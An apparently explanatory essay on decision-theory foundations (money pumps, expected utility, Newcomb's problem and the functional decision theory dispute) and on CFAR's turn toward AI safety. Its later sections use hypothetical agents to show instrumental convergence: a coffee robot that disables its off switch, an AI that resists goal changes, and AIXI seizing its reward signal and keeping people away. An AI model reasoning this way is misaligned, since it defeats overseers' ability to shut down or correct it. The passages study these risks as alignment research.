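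Coherence also has little to do with being right. A person can be 99% sure that the Moon is made of cheese and 1% sure that it is not, and none of these bets would guarantee them a loss.

### Money pumps

A money pump does for preferences what a Dutch book does for beliefs. In Yudkowsky's example, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to get a slice of mushroom pizza, and they pay a penny to have pineapple instead. They then accept two free swaps, from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom. They end up with mushroom, as they would have anyway, but have lost a penny.

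Circular preferences can arise from comparisons that each seem sensible. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a dean who takes a $20 bribe to replace a full professorship at $5,000 a year with an assistant professorship at $6,000. Suppose there is also a post between the two in rank and pay. A candidate might prefer the higher rank when the difference in salary is small and the higher salary when the difference is large. These three preferences form a circle that the dean can exploit.

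Any consistent order of preference among the pizzas would avoid the loss, so the money pump doesn't show which pizza anyone should prefer. The pump works on people who consider each offer separately, but someone who foresees the whole series can refuse the first trade without changing their preferences.

Yudkowsky's hospital example is perhaps more persuasive, because it doesn't need a trickster. An administrator named Robert has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves about a hundred. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more people for less money. To avoid such waste, he has to choose as though he put one consistent price on a life, even if he never thinks of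 a number and doesn't care about money at all. The exception is when an option is too big for his remaining budget, which complicates the choice. In the experiment Yudkowsky took the case from, most people were angry that Robert even considered the question.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far, the administrator knows what each option will achieve. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern extended the idea to choices between lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. Write A ≽ B for "the agent likes A at least as much as B", A ≻ B for "the agent likes A more", and pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. They assumed four axioms:

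1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
4. Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p above zero.

The theorem proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, each outcome can be given a utility so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

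Continuity makes numerical utilities possible. Suppose someone would rather have a week in Lisbon than a week at home, and a week at home than a week of flu. We can assign Lisbon a utility of 1 and flu a utility of 0. If they are indifferent between staying at home and a gamble with an 80% chance of Lisbon and a 20% chance of flu, the week at home has a utility of 0.8.

Most people break the independence axiom in a puzzle that Yudkowsky adapts from the Allais paradox. They prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of v, the first preference requires 1 > 0.9v, so v must be less than 10/9. The second requires 0.45v > 0.5, so v must be more than 10/9, which contradicts the first.

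The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a coin toss in front of it, which allows another money pump. A switch starts at A, the certain million, and the person can move it to B, the 90% chance of $5 million. On heads they get nothing, and on tails they get the option the switch is set to. Before the toss they face the second pair, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, they face the first pair, so they pay another penny to move it back. Either way, they end up with less money than if they had left the switch at A.

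Some people would say they value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that this feeling can be worth something. He also accepts that valuing it does not fit the theory, which uses probabilities only to weight utilities. But he doubts that a minute of comfort is a good reason to give up a likely $5 million.

An agent can satisfy the theorem's axioms whatever its tastes, without storing utilities in its head or caring about "utility" as a separate thing. The theorem takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given, so it doesn't show how to arrive at them. The result also depends on the axioms, of which completeness is the most contested. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the usual claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated choices.

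### Arguments that need no bets

Readers who dislike drawing conclusions about belief from gambling may prefer a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox let degrees of plausibility be any real numbers and asked how they must behave to agree with ordinary logic. He assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A.

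One can build up "A and B and C" by combining A with B and then adding C, or by combining A with the pair B and C. Both ways must give the same plausibility. Cox showed that, with some technical assumptions, this requirement forces plausibilities to follow the rules of probability once they are put on a suitable scale. Yudkowsky's version of the requirement is that learning A and then B should leave a person in the same state as learning B and then A.

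Cox's theorem gives a reason to use probability that does not depend on money or preferences. However, it assumes that a single number can represent how plausible a claim is. Someone who thinks that evidence often supports only a rough range, or that some claims cannot be compared in plausibility, would reject that assumption. Like the Dutch book argument, the theorem also does not determine which probabilities to start with.

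Scoring connects probability to accuracy more directly. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to the answer that turned out to be true. It is 0 if the person was certain and right, and it falls without limit as the probability they gave to the true answer approaches 0. If the true posterior probabilities of the possible answers are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the person reports r₁, r₂ and so on, their expected score is the sum of pᵢ ln rᵢ.

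Honest reporting, with every rᵢ equal to pᵢ, would score the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ. The advantage of any other report is therefore the sum of pᵢ ln(rᵢ/pᵢ). Since ln x is at most x − 1, this advantage is at most the sum of pᵢ(rᵢ/pᵢ − 1), which is the sum of the rᵢ minus the sum of the pᵢ. Both sums are 1, so the advantage is at most zero. It equals zero only if the report matches the posterior.

In the mammogram case, the posterior probability of cancer after a positive test was 7.8%, and someone who reports that figure has an expected score of about −0.27. A doctor who says 75%, as many do, can expect −1.30, and one who ignores the test and stays at 1% can expect −0.37. Yudkowsky calls Bayesian updating a law because, although people may use any method they like, no method has a better expected score than reporting the posterior.

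The proof covers only the expected score, and the doctor who says 75% still gets the better score whenever the patient does have cancer. The proof also assumes the true posterior, so someone with a bad prior can update perfectly and still score worse than a rival who started with better information.

None of these results gives a procedure that a person can follow. Full probabilities for just 100 yes-or-no questions would require a number for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible combinations of answers. The theorems also don't show that an approximation gets better with each rule it obeys. As with the left-hand rule in the maze, correcting one part of a method that works may make the whole method worse.

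### Newcomb's problem

An agent with unlimited computing power would still need to know which probabilities to use when comparing its options. Decision theorists disagree about which ones are right, and Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows why.

A person faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. They can take box B alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time guessed what they would do. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected them to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected them to take both. She has now gone. For simplicity, we treat dollars as units of utility.

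| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theorists judge each choice by the outcome a person should expect, given that they make it. If a person takes only box B, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it, so their expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. If they take both boxes, it is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theorists therefore recommend taking only box B. By the same calculation, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

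Causal decision theorists ask what each choice would bring about. The money is already in box B or it isn't, and the person's choice can't change that. If p is the probability that it is there, taking only box B gives an expected $1,000,000p, and taking both boxes gives $1,000 more for every value of p. A friend who could see into box B would advise taking both boxes whatever they saw.

People who follow this advice usually leave with $1,000 instead of the million dollars that those who ignore it usually get. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that the reward does not make them rational. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, Yudkowsky says that he would "rather have a million dollars".

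The evidential approach has trouble with other cases. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion makes people both enjoy smoking and develop cancer. Someone who would enjoy a cigarette has no reason to refuse it, because refusing cannot remove the lesion. But choosing to smoke would be evidence that they have the lesion, so on the standard evidential approach they should abstain. It seems that a good theory should recommend both taking one box and smoking, but neither approach recommends both.

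### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, offer a theory that does. They wrote it at MIRI, as part of the mathematical work on ideal agents known as agent foundations. They keep probabilities and expected utility, but they change what the agent imagines varying when it compares its options:

- An evidential agent picks the act a with the highest E(V | act = a), the expected value given that it does a.
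- A causal agent picks the act with the highest E(V | do(act = a)). The "do" means setting the act to a and changing only what the act causes.
- A functional agent picks the output with the highest E(V | do(F = a)). F is the output of the agent's own decision procedure, and everything that depends on that output changes with it.

Yudkowsky and Soares start with two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, the other will too, because they are computing the same sum. They think a good predictor is like the second calculator. She has a model of the person's reasoning, so she very probably predicted whatever the person concludes. A functional agent therefore compares "I take one box and it is probably full" with "I take both and box B is probably empty", and takes one box. A lesion involves no model of anyone's reasoning, so the same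 agent smokes.

In most decisions, everything correlated with a person's choice is an effect of that choice. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three theories give the same answer in these cases. The theories differ when something, such as a prediction or an identical twin's choice, is correlated with the decision but not caused by it.

Functional decision theory compares most favourably with causal and evidential decision theory in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers them a lift if they will pay her $1,000 in the city. She cannot enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the traveller is safe in the city, paying is a pure loss under both rival theories. People who follow either one know they would not pay, so they cannot honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them behind. Someone who follows functional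 decision theory would pay, and so usually gets the lift.

An agent that follows causal decision theory and heard about such a situation in advance would want to commit itself to paying. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence against the theory, since anyone who follows it and expects to meet predictors has a reason to stop following it. Some causal theorists accept that there is such a reason but don't see it as a problem, because they think it can be wise to become a certain sort of person even if that person will sometimes choose badly.

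Another of the paper's arguments uses the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death can predict perfectly whether he will stay or flee to Aleppo. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it acts as though it has at least a 50% chance of surviving. Suppose someone offers the agent, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. The coin would give it a real 50% chance of keeping a life it values at $1,000,000, but the agent refuses because it calculates that the coin wouldn't improve its chances. This is a strong objection to causal decision theory, although many causal theorists deny that their theory has this result when properly stated.

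The new theory has a large gap of its own. A decision procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so to consider a different output, the agent has to imagine that a mathematical truth is false and work out what else would change. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. In their formal version, someone has to give the agent a finished diagram of what depends on what.

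### The criticisms by Schwarz and MacAskill

Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic decision theorist, refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected the paper. Schwarz explained in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why he thought the theory was wrong as well as badly presented.

Suppose somebody can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows that nothing like this will ever happen to them again. Schwarz says of course they should pay. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they can predict a refusal. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed, so it is too late to avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

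He also disputes that functional agents do better. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay are better off. Functional agents come out ahead only if one also counts how rarely they are blackmailed, and even then someone might punish them for their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this would be unfair, because the punishment depends on how agents decide rather than on what they do. But they have no precise definition of a fair problem, and Schwarz thinks their rough one suits their own theory. For example, a causal theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the result depends on what is in a box, which the person cannot control.

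In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. Under the theory, he should therefore have children, which leaves him with a worse life than someone in his position who followed causal decision theory. One commenter replied that people who follow functional decision theory are more likely to exist, which is something the man wants. Schwarz answered that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better. The case is strange, but it shows how much the theory relies on considering possibilities that the person already knows to be false.

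Schwarz thinks that getting agents to resist threats and cooperate with each other doesn't require a new decision theory, and that it is simpler to change what they care about. A proud person would rather suffer than give in to a blackmailer, and someone who cares about their twin will not betray that twin.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, added a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Someone has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they take it. The right box is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she expected them to take the right one. If she had expected them to take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. Her predictions are wrong one time in a trillion trillion. Nobody else is left in the universe,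 so the person has no reputation to protect.

An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the bomb. MacAskill thinks this refutes the theory because it breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the one that is best for them.

Abram Demski, a decision theorist sympathetic to the MIRI approach, replied that the better choice depends on when one does the calculation. Before the prediction, a person disposed to take the left box pays nothing and has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. A person disposed to take the right box always pays $100. The first disposition is better unless burning to death is as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. Demski compared MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses, and then says the bet was irrational. He added that nobody should pose a decision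 problem without saying how people come to be in it.

MacAskill objected to judging choices by earlier probabilities. Someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found they prefer hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees, and says that the earlier probabilities are for judging a complete plan, such as "choose whichever I turn out to like". In most situations the best plan is to use new information in the ordinary way. The best plan can differ from this only when someone else's prediction of the plan has consequences.

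Another supporter in the same discussion conceded more, saying that people may well have selfish values that the MIRI theories cannot represent. If the predictor worked by simulating the person, someone who sees the bomb might be the simulation. Someone who cares only about themselves could reason that their choice does not matter if they are simulated, and that they should avoid the bomb if they are real.

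MacAskill's less dramatic objections may be harder to answer. A predictor need not model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, she can do better than chance by asking where a person comes from. A functional agent would apparently treat this as mere correlation and take both boxes, so the theory would no longer give the answer that made it attractive. It is also unclear when two physical systems are computing the same thing. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. It could be computing different answers, or the same answers in a different notation, and MacAskill thinks no further fact settles which.

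Demski accepts that defining these dependencies is a serious problem. He says he would consider it damning if other theories could avoid it, but he thinks causal theorists will eventually face it too, because physics is mathematical. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects this defence in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), arguing that a causal agent never has to imagine that a false mathematical statement is true.

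MacAskill suggests judging acts and characters separately. Taking both boxes can be the right act, even though it is better to be someone who would take only one. Demski replies that causal agents who could choose their own decision procedure would often choose a functional one, while functional agents would keep theirs. By July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* described the debate as an impasse, with each side holding to its intuitions, and proposed treating functional decision theory as an account of commitment. That would fit the examples well, since Schwarz and MacAskill mostly ask what someone should do once they see the bomb, while Yudkowsky and Soares ask what disposition that person should have had before anyone predicted their choice.

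## The case that this project helps prepare for superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares studied Newcomb's problem because they thought people would have a better chance of building a safe superintelligence if they first understood how an ideal agent would choose. Anna Salamon hoped that CFAR would reduce the risk from superintelligence by helping the people working on that risk to think better.

People often treat two separate arguments that the project helps prepare for superintelligence as one. The first is that AI risk is unusually hard to judge, so better human reasoning would help. The second is that a superintelligence would probably resemble the ideal agent, an expected-utility maximiser, so the mathematics of that agent allows some predictions in advance. Either argument could be right without the other. Training might make AI researchers wiser even if a superintelligence turns out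 to look nothing like the ideal agent. It's also possible that the mathematics would describe a superintelligence well even if no workshop improved anyone's judgement.

### Judging a danger before it happens

Engineers make aircraft safer by studying crashes. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to study what went wrong, so people have to judge the danger beforehand from arguments and indirect evidence. A researcher who has spent ten years on alignment also can't easily tell whether the risk has fallen, whereas someone who works on nuclear disarmament can count warheads.

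In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), a chapter in an academic book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky argued that human judgement is especially unreliable in cases like this. Most of the chapter describes psychological experiments and what they imply for disasters that have never happened.

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can remember an instance of it. Many people who live on flood plains don't buy insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it, and they seem to prepare for the worst flood they remember rather than the worst one possible. Dams can raise the average yearly loss from floods, because they stop the small floods, people then take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through does more damage. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people may underestimate the risk of one for the same reason.

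Detail also misleads people. In 1982 Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, which is another case of the conjunction fallacy. For the same reason, a detailed story about an AI takeover may seem more likely than the bare claim that one will occur.

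Yudkowsky also describes an experiment in which students gave ranges they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity. The true value fell outside the range 42.6% of the time instead of the expected 2%. In another experiment, smoke came into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only a tenth did so when they sat with two actors who ignored it. If people judge how serious a danger is by how others react, a whole profession can fail to raise an alarm because its members see no one else worrying.

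These experiments are a good reason to distrust quick judgements about AI, but they don't show that people underestimate the risk. Somebody who has seen *The Terminator* can easily picture a robot uprising, so they should be suspicious of their fears too. Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases can make people reason worse, because they can always find one to accuse an opponent of. He advises them to look at the facts of an argument before the psychology of the people who believe it.

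### Do AI experts need the help?

Salamon's 2016 proposals to train AI researchers led to a long discussion of this question. One sceptic argued that the people most likely to affect AI safety know a lot about AI and have already succeeded at something difficult, so it is odd to assume that they reason badly. If they lack anything, it is probably knowledge of ethics or the philosophy of mind, which they could get by working with philosophers.

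Another reader answered with a story that Kahneman tells about himself. He and a team of experts writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making estimated that it would take about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum specialist how long similar teams had taken. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team ignored this and carried on, and the book took eight years. Kahneman had helped discover the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, but he still fell for it.

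The story shows that experts can fail to apply what they know. The sceptic replied that if Kahneman couldn't avoid the planning fallacy, teachers of rationality were unlikely to cure anyone else of it. A third participant thought this went too far, because knowing about a bias could make people less prone to it without making them immune.

An AI researcher may not want to believe that their work is dangerous, and the sceptic noted that an AI safety researcher may not want to believe that their work is unnecessary. Both are plausible, so neither side gains much by bringing up the other's motives.

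People also disagreed about how much training someone needs to follow the argument for AI risk. Salamon later said she had wanted Bayes' theorem in CFAR's curriculum partly because she thought it helped people do this. One reader told her that the argument was not complicated, and that a short story about postage stamps had convinced them some fifteen years earlier, when they knew nothing about Bayesian reasoning. They thought the usual obstacle was an unwillingness to take strange ideas seriously, and that it might be better to find people who already think independently than to train everyone else. This is a reasonable point about accepting the basic worry, but Salamon's case for CFAR was mostly about deciding how to respond to it, which is harder.

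### CFAR's turn to AI safety

AI was part of CFAR's history from the start. According to a *New York Times* profile quoted in Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Salamon, who was working at MIRI, volunteered to find out how to overcome this. The first camps in 2012 included a class or two on AI. CFAR then dropped the subject from its standard workshops, though Salamon still had AI in mind when she decided whom to admit.

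In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would concentrate on AI safety. Salamon (2016), in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, wrote that such work was "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" than by the number of people who supported it. She meant that the field lacked people who could work out, separately and together, what would help. Recruiting more people to repeat a conclusion without knowing the reasons for it would not fix that shortage.

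CFAR chose to teach three groups: AI students, researchers and project managers who cared about AI safety and wanted to think better; effective altruists who were deciding on a career; and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works, even in a subject this confusing. CFAR believed that a few people could make a large difference because it had looked for an extremely competent group that already had the problem under control and hadn't found one.

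Salamon promised "Brier-boosting, not signal-boosting". CFAR would try to make people's predictions more accurate, as measured by something like the Brier score, instead of spreading its own opinions about AI. One reader of CFAR's announcement pointed out that lower Brier scores are better, so nobody should want to boost them. The same reader also made a more serious objection. Suppose that an event happens and four people had given it probabilities of 50%, 40%, 1% and one in a million. The Brier score adds a penalty of (1 − p)²:

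| Probability given | Brier penalty | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 40% | 0.36 | −0.92 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.0001% | 1.00 | −13.82 |

If an event happens, the difference in Brier score between forecasts of 50% and 40% is over five times as large as the difference between forecasts of one in a hundred and one in a million. The logarithmic score rates the one-in-a-million forecast as much worse than the one-in-a-hundred forecast, which seems right. The choice of score therefore matters a lot for rare catastrophes, where people's estimates may differ by a factor of thousands.

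By 2019 Salamon had another reason for the training. She thought that taking superintelligence seriously could disorient people, and compared it to losing a religion. Someone at the beach with friends might find that their conversation now seemed meaningless beside the fate of humanity. Others wondered whether it was still acceptable to spend money on themselves, or whether ordinary moral rules still applied when so much was at stake. Salamon thought people could get over these confusions with help, and CFAR staff joked about renaming the organization the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios".

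### Recruits and money

Rationality training and AI safety were linked in practice before the announcement. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, recommended a grant of $111,757 for CFAR to train 45 promising AI students. Kumar (2016) sets out the proposal in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*. According to the proposal, even people with very high IQs have biases that are likely to distort their judgement about alignment, and leaders in the field had found practice in overcoming them crucial. Psychological research supports the general claim about biases, but the proposal relies on those leaders' reports about themselves to show that practice helps.

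In July 2015 CFAR ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows programme, which lasted almost three weeks. Open Philanthropy understood it to have been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI", according to a passage that Rice and Naik reproduce. The same passage expresses doubts about CFAR's management and says that CFAR had otherwise improved little in two years. In 2018 CFAR and MIRI started the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops and ran eight that year. The workshops combined rationality classes with sessions on forecasting and the technical problems of alignment. Many participants attended several, returning to their jobs or universities for months in between. By late 2019 these programmes took up about half of CFAR's workshop days.

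Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 in 2016 and $1,000,000 in 2018 for general support, each over two years. It gave about $1.2 million more for summer programmes, including one for high-school students, and a final $375,000 in 2020. According to CFAR's account of its finances, a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from donors concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to reduce the risk in other ways. Effective altruists also provided much of the workshop income. They were more willing to pay the $3,900 fee because they had heard that a workshop would make them better at doing good.

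CFAR brought people into AI safety. This is weaker evidence that it made them reason better, because the same staff might have joined after three weeks of mathematics among people who cared about AI, even without any rationality classes.

### Would one cause bend the method?

Many supporters had valued CFAR because it was "cause-neutral", meaning it taught people to think without telling them what to work on. Some of them disliked the new focus on AI safety even though they agreed it was important.

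One early participant said they would probably stop their modest annual donations to CFAR. If CFAR's staff thought AI risk was the most important cause, taught people who worked on it and socialised with others who agreed, they would be tempted to promote only methods of reasoning that supported this view. Students would get the best of the tools that encourage people to work on AI risk, which might not be the best tools overall. CFAR would also miss what other kinds of people could have taught it. Since progress on AI risk is so hard to measure, it would have trouble noticing any of this. The donor was happy for CFAR to run seminars for AI researchers, but thought that devoting all of its effort to AI risk, instead of half, would do more harm than good.

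Commenting on CFAR's announcement, another reader worried that participants would feel more pressure to accept the community's view of AI than to think the question through. A participant in its May workshop said they were willing to come partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, whose work they doubted. But a supporter argued that people can plan better together if each knows that all the others are committed to AI safety, which they can't know in an organisation that presents itself as neutral.

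Salamon replied nine days after the announcement. She said CFAR would tell participants everything they would want to know, even if its staff thought some of the information misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers, whatever their beliefs, and avoid any method that would stop working if participants knew how it worked. But she said CFAR was too small to serve every use of rationality equally, and its staff would not pretend to have no opinions. Salamon admitted that she had handled the matter badly with two of her co-founders, Julia Galef and Valentine Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation. Galef stepped down as president at the end of 2016 and started a project to help decision-makers form more accurate beliefs.

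These promises would protect participants from manipulation if CFAR kept them. They do less to address the donor's main worry, because even honest teachers can develop a narrow set of techniques if they test them mostly on one kind of person. When Zolayvar (2016) wrote in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* that CFAR's mission was now partly about AI safety, Salamon objected to the wording. She suggested "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but added that she hadn't worked out how to say it clearly.

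### From consistent choices to shared subgoals

The argument about machines doesn't depend on whether CFAR taught anyone anything. It starts from the coherence theorems and has roughly five steps:

1. An agent whose choices fit no consistent set of probabilities and utilities will sometimes waste what it has, as the pizza eater wasted a penny.
2. People who develop an AI have reasons to remove such waste, and so does an AI that can improve itself.
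3. A superintelligence would therefore waste little that humans could notice, and people could best predict it by assuming that it maximises expected utility.
4. Whatever an agent wants, it can usually get more of it by surviving, keeping its goals and acquiring resources.
5. So a superintelligence would probably pursue survival and resources unless its makers gave it goals that these do not serve.

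The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the fourth step "instrumental convergence". Salamon said CFAR roughly followed the model in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee. It succeeds 95% of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% if it leaves the switch alone and 95% if it disables the switch. The robot doesn't need to fear death to prefer disabling the switch, and the calculation would be the same if its goal were to cure a disease or count grains of sand.

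Now suppose the robot is clumsy, and there is a 15% chance that tampering with the switch will ruin the delivery. Tampering then gives it a 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81%, chance of success, so it leaves the switch alone. This robot would look safe in every test, but a more skilful robot with the same goal would not be safe. This is why many rationalists don't find the good behaviour of weaker systems very reassuring.

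A similar calculation applies to goals. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Likewise, an AI will expect to get less of what it currently wants if its makers change its goal.

Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues tried to design an agent without this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). One proposal was to adjust the agent's utilities so that it would be indifferent to whether anyone pressed its off switch. Such an agent has no reason to stop people from pressing the switch, but it has no reason to keep the switch working either, or to include one in any new AI it builds. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. This is probably the clearest example of researchers using mathematics to find a problem before anyone had a machine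 to test.

The second and third steps are the weakest, because it is uncertain whether real AI systems become coherent as they become more capable. The fourth step is a claim about most goals rather than a theorem, since an agent that wanted only to switch itself off could satisfy every axiom. Whether it applies to real systems therefore depends largely on which goals developers actually produce.

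### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In its agent foundations programme, MIRI tried to describe an ideal agent in full. Soares defended this approach in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) by comparing it to chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end. Nobody could run such a program, but anyone who couldn't describe it did not yet understand the problem. Soares wanted to know which parts of alignment people could not solve even with unlimited computing power.

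The coherence theorems leave open which probabilities an agent should start with. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer for an agent that has to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a sequence, and a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The prior probability of a sequence x is then

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p whose output begins with x.

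In the usual version, no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. To predict the next bit, the agent discards the programs that have been wrong and compares the weights of the rest. Suppose the sequence so far is 010101. A 20-bit program prints "01" forever, and a 35-bit program prints "01" a thousand times and then switches to 1s. Both fit the evidence, but the shorter program has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as much weight. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations.

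If some 100-bit program produces the true sequence, M gives every opening stretch of that sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent's total logarithmic score therefore never falls below −100 × ln 2, or about −69, however long it predicts. This means it can make only a limited number of serious mistakes before it learns the pattern.

But nobody can compute M, because that would require knowing which programs eventually print something and which run forever without result, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. The weights also depend on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of any program, which matters little in the long run but could greatly affect a prediction about next year.

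In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned this predictor into an agent called AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after any series of observations. Up to some fixed time limit, AIXI follows the policy π with the highest

sum of 2^(−length of q) × R(π, q) over every program q,

where R(π, q) is the total reward that the policy would collect if q were the real environment. So AIXI combines Solomonoff's prior, Bayesian updating and expected utility in one definition.

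AIXI is useful for thinking about alignment because people can ask what it would do without building it. It maximises a reward signal, so if it could take over the device that sends the signal, it would do so and then keep people away from it. Greater intelligence would only make it better at this. AIXI also can't fully model itself. Its hypotheses are all computer programs, but AIXI itself can't be computed, so none of them exactly describes a world with AIXI in it. Because it treats its own thinking as happening outside the world, it might, as Yudkowsky pointed out, drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen.

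### Being unsure about mathematics

AIXI, like the ideal agent of the coherence theorems, is never unsure about a calculation. A real machine would be unsure about some calculations, just as a person may be unsure whether a forty-digit number is prime. Scott Garrabrant, CFAR co-founder Andrew Critch and three others at MIRI gave a theory of this kind of uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016).

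"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price works as a probability. Each day a theorem-prover settles a few more statements. Traders follow fixed strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, where unsettled shares can take any values consistent with what has been proved so far. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

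Garrabrant and his colleagues also described an algorithm that achieves this. It simulates a growing list of traders and each day looks for prices at which their combined bets cannot make more than a negligible profit. Someone who knows whether the forty-digit number is prime can still win some money from the market, but no efficient strategy can win an unlimited amount. This seems a fairer standard for a reasoner who hasn't had time to do the calculation.

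Prices in a market like this become sensible over time. For example, if no efficient trader can find a pattern in digits of π too far along for anyone to calculate, the price of a statement like "this digit of π is a 7" settles at about 10%. Whole families of provable statements also come to have high prices before the theorem-prover reaches each one, and statements about the market's own prices come to be priced accurately. However, most of the guarantees concern what happens eventually, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

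### Agents that are part of the world

Demski and Garrabrant collected the remaining problems in *Embedded Agency* (2018). They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to understand and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Alexei can keep a complete model of the game in his head, and nothing in the game can damage his brain. AIXI is like Alexei, but a machine that people built would be like Emmy.

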